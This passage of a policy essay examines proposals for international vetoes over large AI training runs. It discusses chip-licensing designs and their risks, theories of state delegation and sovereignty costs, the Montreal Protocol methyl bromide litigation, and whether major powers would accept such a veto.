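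Coercion is harder to fix with engineering. A keyholder could demand trade concessions in exchange for its signature, much as Trump tied the Saudi nuclear agreement to recognition of Israel. Letting a majority extend the old rules takes this power away from any single state, but with three approvers, any two could still coerce the third.

Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite rule, under which a chip's licence needs a signature from only one of several major states. Disabling the chip would then require all of them to refuse. This protects a country on good terms with at least one of these states, but it also lets each of them license its own dangerous project. The rule would work against terrorists or stolen chips, which no major state wants to protect, but would be nearly useless against a major state.

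The most serious risk is to essential services, because hospitals, banks and power companies may come to depend on AI systems that run on licensed chips. In Petrie's design, the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip restarts. After a power cut, a hospital's AI service would therefore have to wait for new signatures, possibly while communications were also down.

One remedy is to exempt some work from the veto. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving chips permission, which no one could withdraw, to run certain approved workloads, such as answering users' questions with a model that the authorities have confirmed to be safe. Small groups of chips with slow outside connections could run anything. If a licence expired, the chips could still do all of this, and only large-scale AI research would stop. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome a single state's power to veto further research,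 since the risks of that research would fall on everyone.

A licence that lasts for months, or a chip that slows down gradually after its licence expires, gives a hospital time to move its work elsewhere and governments time to negotiate. But it also gives a forbidden training run more time. The parties could reduce this trade-off by giving deployed services long licences and large training runs short ones, if the chips can reliably detect which is running.

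Aarne and Petrie think exemptions would be technically very difficult to include in early versions of flexHEG, but that developers might add them later. The first chips with a built-in veto could therefore lack the best protection against its misuse. Until that protection exists, governments would be wise to keep such chips out of essential services.

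## What ceding a veto costs a state

A government that lets an outsider block its decisions has to ask permission, wait for an answer and justify its decisions, even if the outsider never refuses. Scholars of law and politics have tried to define what a state loses this way and explain why it accepts the loss.

### Why states hand over authority

Giving an international body a veto is a form of international delegation. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) define this as two or more states granting an international body the authority to decide or act. A veto held by one foreign government, like the American veto over South Korea's nuclear fuel, falls outside their definition but has many of the same drawbacks for the state that cedes it.

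A specialised body builds up knowledge that no single member has. It can settle details as they arise, so members do not have to renegotiate the treaty each time. It can also check whether members keep promises they are tempted to break, which makes the promises easier to believe.

Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of all international agreements delegate some authority, even if only a little, most commonly for settling disputes. States turned to outside bodies more when an agreement was hard to enforce, the future was uncertain, or the parties were numerous or very different. An AI treaty would have at least the first two problems.

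Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, argue that significant delegations are nonetheless very rare. They point out that under a definition as broad as Bradley and Kelley's, a country delegates authority to the International Olympic Committee by letting it award medals. They found only a few cases of states handing over important decisions, most conspicuously to the UN Security Council and the European Union, and saw no trend towards more. These findings are compatible because states delegate many minor decisions but few important ones, and a veto over a country's most advanced AI would be an important one.

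### Why a promise should be costly to break

Other governments will give more in return for a promise if they expect the state to keep it. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2003) lists three ways to make a promise more credible: putting it in a formal treaty, adding a procedure for settling disputes, and monitoring compliance. All three make a violation more damaging to the state that commits it. An outside veto probably has a similar effect, because a state that goes ahead after a refusal cannot easily claim that it misunderstood the rules.

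States still leave these features out of many agreements, and Guzman argues that they do so because punishment between states is wasteful. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, but when a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation or suffers sanctions, and the injured state usually gets little or nothing.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a breach would do 100 units of damage to the two parties together. Under a weak agreement, the chance of a breach is 30 per cent and punishment does another 10 units of damage to the violator, so the expected joint loss is 0.3 × 110, or 33. A stricter agreement raises the punishment to 150. If this cuts the chance of a breach to 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 250, or 25. If it cuts the chance only to 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to 50, and the parties would be better off with the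 weak agreement.

The answer changes if a breach is catastrophic. With damage of 10,000 instead of 100, the strict agreement is better even if it cuts the chance of a breach only to 20 per cent (an expected loss of 2,030, against 3,003). Two governments that agree about how well a veto works can therefore still disagree about whether to have one, because they differ on how dangerous a forbidden training run would be.

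### Six kinds of loss

Scholars often use the term "sovereignty cost" for what a state loses when it delegates authority. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whom Bradley and Kelley quote, apply it to losses ranging from a worse outcome on one issue to the loss of authority over a whole field and "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty". Their work belongs to a wider debate about hard and soft law. Hard law consists of precise, binding duties that an outside body can interpret and apply. Soft law relaxes at least one of these features, so it is easier to agree on and states give up less sovereignty. An outside veto is at the hard end, and a duty to consult a neighbour is much softer.

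Bradley and Kelley think the term "sovereignty cost" can be misleading, because making binding agreements is itself an exercise of sovereignty, as the court said in the *Wimbledon* case. A Brookings book chapter on American sovereignty (2017) draws a more useful distinction, describing a balance among authority, autonomy and influence. A state that accepts a veto may keep its ultimate authority, including the right to leave the treaty, while giving up some freedom of action and gaining influence over what others do.

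For a veto, it helps to separate six costs:

- **Legal authority** is the right to make a decision alone. The state may still be able to build the data centre after a refusal, but doing so is now a breach. West Germany's warships are an example.
- **Democratic control** is the power of voters and parliaments over the decision. Voters can remove their own government but not a foreign council. Parliaments may also lose power to their own governments, which usually represent the state abroad, as happened in secret with the Quebec Agreement.
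- **Secrecy** suffers because a holder needs information to decide. This cost is high in chemical weapons inspections and would be higher in AI data centres.
- **Delay** costs something even when the answer is yes, as British computer exporters found under CoCom.
- **Dependence** grows as a state builds its industry around approvals or supplies that it cannot replace. The Gulf states' chip deals carry this risk.
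- **Unequal standing** means living under terms that others do not face, which is South Korea's complaint about nuclear fuel.

The same terms can also affect states very differently. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic. Both may accept the same limits on nuclear weapons work, but the limits barely restrict the Dominican Republic because it has neither the ability nor the wish to build a bomb. Similarly, a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would restrict the United States and China far more than a country without a large AI company.

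How much a state gives up by ceding a veto also depends on the subject. Delegating authority over outer space or international waters is a relatively small concession, because no state governed those areas alone. Security is the largest concession, because the state's survival is at stake. Allowing inspections on a state's own territory is also a larger concession than accepting reports sent from abroad. A veto over training runs would affect security, domestic industry and physical access at once.

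Ceding a veto can become a greater sacrifice after a state has signed. In the 1960s the United States let the International Court of Justice settle disputes under a treaty on consular relations, which mostly concerned matters such as the immunity of consuls. From the late 1990s the court applied the treaty's provision on the rights of arrested foreigners to American death penalty cases. The United States withdrew from the court's jurisdiction over the treaty in 2005. The treaty's wording had not changed, but the court was now ruling on something Americans cared about much more. The same could easily happen with a veto over AI, because the kind of training run that seems like ordinary business at signing may later decide a military contest.

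### Permission to make a pesticide

A state can also accept an outside body's decisions internationally while its own courts refuse to enforce them. This happened in the United States over methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties decided that developed countries must stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed to permit. This is a rule of prior consent, because the ban applied unless the parties agreed to an exemption.

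The American request for 2005 began in May 2002, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited users to apply. EPA biologists and economists reviewed the applications, and in February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses. Two international expert groups evaluated the request. The parties deadlocked that November and had to call an extra meeting in March 2004. They then allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 were new production and imports and 1,283 came from existing stocks. The EPA issued its final rule in December 2004, more than two and a half years after it invited applications.

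The parties had also attached conditions. Countries were to do everything technically and economically feasible to reduce their use, and to take available stocks into account. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA for ignoring these conditions. The EPA had authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks seemed to be at least as large as the critical-use allowance. It had also let other users draw on those stocks. An expert for the NRDC estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

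### Why the conditions were not law

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the EPA. The U.S. Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only if they were consistent with the Montreal Protocol, and the NRDC argued that the parties' later decisions therefore limited what the EPA could do. The court disagreed because the decisions were not part of the protocol, which contained only an "agreement to agree" on exemptions and set no conditions for the decisions to interpret.

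The judges also saw a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. They gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty with Germany and France. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American law had changed.

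But the court avoided deciding whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional. It instead read the protocol and the Clean Air Act as creating a political commitment, which other countries could enforce through negotiation. They had not tried to, and the parties approved the American exemptions for 2006 without any apparent complaint about the EPA's rule.

Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted a week after the ruling that legal commentators had focused on the constitutional passage. The ruling was narrower than their reaction suggests. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the court had not decided whether the United States must obey an international tribunal whose judgments it has promised to accept.

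For an AI treaty, the ruling matters most when the veto holder attaches conditions to its approval. Suppose an international agency approves an American company's training run on condition that inspectors can test the model every week. If the treaty leaves such conditions to later decisions, an American court would probably not enforce them unless domestic law already required the company to comply.

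### What Congress can still do

The D.C. Circuit said that such agreements were not the law of the land "without congressional action", which leaves Congress several options. One is to pass a law after each decision. This is the safest course legally, but it would be far too slow for individual training runs, and Congress could refuse.

Congress could also put the ban into American law and allow only the exceptions that the outside body approves. A refusal would then leave in place an American ban that courts could enforce. The methyl bromide law worked partly this way, which is why the dispute was about the conditions of a permission and not a refusal. Congress would still need to write the main conditions into the law or give an American regulator the power to impose them.

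A third option is to accept certain later decisions in advance. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties make "adjustments" that bind members without a new ratification, and the Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include them. The 1997 deadline for methyl bromide was an adjustment, but both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not. Despite its general definition of the protocol, Congress told the EPA to follow the methyl bromide phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and to be no stricter. An AI law could accept adjustments to a compute threshold in advance, though a company would probably challenge it on the constitutional ground that the court avoided.

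The president can also promise to use existing powers in a certain way, as long as that use is lawful. None of these methods can bind a later Congress, which can override a treaty in domestic law while the United States remains bound by it under international law. The law that lets the president refuse chemical weapons inspections shows that Congress is willing to create such conflicts.

### Germany and China

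Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, directly addresses the question that the American judges avoided. Article 24 allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by passing a law, and to accept limits on its sovereign powers when it joins a system of collective security. Article 23 has stricter rules for the European Union, including two-thirds majorities in both houses for changes that affect the content of the Basic Law. Article 79 protects some principles, including democracy and human dignity, even from constitutional amendment.

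Germany could give an international AI agency a veto without amending its constitution, though its courts could still review the transfer of authority. As worded, the power to make such transfers covers organisations but not a single foreign state, so a German government that wanted to give the United States a say over its data centres would need a different legal basis.

China's constitution has no similar clause. Its preamble commits the country to mutual respect for sovereignty and non-interference in internal affairs. But China's official statements do not reject all outside inspection. When it signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, it declared that it supported verification under the treaty's terms and firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights, including espionage, that infringed its sovereignty. It has also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections.

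China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. This position is compatible with a veto that China shares on equal terms, but it is much harder to reconcile with Forethought's project, whose founders do not include China, or with a club of chip suppliers that sets conditions for everyone else.

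### Lowering the cost

Negotiators can make a veto easier to accept, but most of the ways to do it also make it less effective.

| Design choice | What the state gains | What the agreement loses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Freedom to do everything not on the list | Risky work can move to activities that the list leaves out |
| Deadline with tacit approval | Protection from endless delay | An overworked holder may let a dangerous project through |
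| Stated grounds for refusal | A basis for challenging a refusal | The holder cannot act on a danger that nobody foresaw |
| Appeal | A second hearing | A final decision takes longer, and more people see the secrets |
| Expiry | A chance to renegotiate or leave | The state can wait for the veto to end |
| Reciprocity | Equal standing and a say over the other side | Either side can block stricter rules |

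Bradley and Kelley add that a body's independence depends on how precisely the states define its task, how closely they oversee it, how it votes, who pays for it and how easily members can leave. The Security Council has wide power partly because it can act on any "threat to the peace", a phrase it interprets itself. An AI agency that could refuse any "unsafe" training run would have similar freedom. A list of forbidden capabilities would limit the agency, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

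States can weaken a veto by withholding money from the body that holds it, a method that is easily overlooked. In the 1990s the United States withheld its UN dues to demand reform. By contrast, Iran and the United States set money aside in advance for the tribunal that settles claims between them, so that it could work independently. An AI agency that had to ask the countries it regulates for its budget every year would probably hesitate to refuse their largest projects.

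The choices also affect one another. A deadline is much less dangerous if the holder has enough staff and can stop a run after it has begun. An appeal does little harm if the project stays on hold until it is decided, but it could defeat the purpose of the veto if training continued in the meantime. Reciprocity is probably the most valuable choice for rivals, because each gets a say over the other's most dangerous projects, which it could not get by staying out.

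States could also accept advice instead of a veto. Bradley and Kelley note that advice can carry weight, and that states may be more willing to use a body that cannot bind them. But a UN committee told the United States in 2006 to close its Guantanamo Bay detention camp, and the camp stayed open. Advice suits problems in which governments mostly want the same thing and lack information, but it is a poor way to stop a government that is determined to go ahead.

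### Would a major power accept one over AI?

No major power will probably agree to give a third party a veto over its AI. The United States and China would have to give up the most, since they have the most advanced AI to restrict, and states lose the most by delegating authority over security. The two also distrust each other, and states lose more by sharing authority when they want different things. The few large delegations on record give little reason to expect otherwise. The five permanent members of the Security Council gave it great power over other states but kept a veto for themselves. The members of the European Union share much more authority, but Guzman and Landsidle attribute this to unique circumstances after the Second World War. The United States once accepted a British veto over the atomic bomb, but members of Congress wanted to end it as soon as they found out.

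The domestic obstacles are serious too. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and courts may not enforce later decisions made under it. A country's legal right to withdraw is also worth much less if its chips stop working when it leaves, or if it has fallen behind a rival while obeying the rules. AI could therefore easily be an exception to some scholars' argument that a state loses little by delegating because it can always leave. Guzman and Landsidle quote one version of that argument, which makes an exception for coercion and "extreme exit costs".

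The best argument for ceding a veto is that a government should compare doing so with what will happen without an agreement, which may be much worse than the freedom it has today. West Germany accepted limits on its weapons because the alternative was continued occupation without an army. The United States accepted a British veto when it wanted to pool the two countries' work on the atomic bomb. Even in peacetime, it asked the other parties to the Montreal Protocol for permission to make a pesticide, because its own restraint would have done little for the ozone layer if other countries had kept producing. All five permanent members of the Security Council have also agreed to inspections that they have no right to refuse under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

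This evidence shows that a major power can accept an outside veto, but it is far from showing that one would accept a veto over its most important technology. The pesticide was worth little compared with AI, nobody has tested the inspections, and the American promise to Britain lasted less than five years. The veto West Germany accepted lasted much longer, but West Germany was not a major power at the time.

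The reply is strongest if both governments come to believe that an uncontrolled training run anywhere could destroy them. Each would then want a veto over the other's runs, and the obvious thing to offer in return would be a veto over its own. A serious accident might persuade them, although it might also make each more determined to get ahead. Without that shared fear, neither is likely to accept more than a narrow, reciprocal veto with clear terms for withdrawal. Even that would be easier to negotiate while neither is sure which of them will be ahead when the veto first matters.
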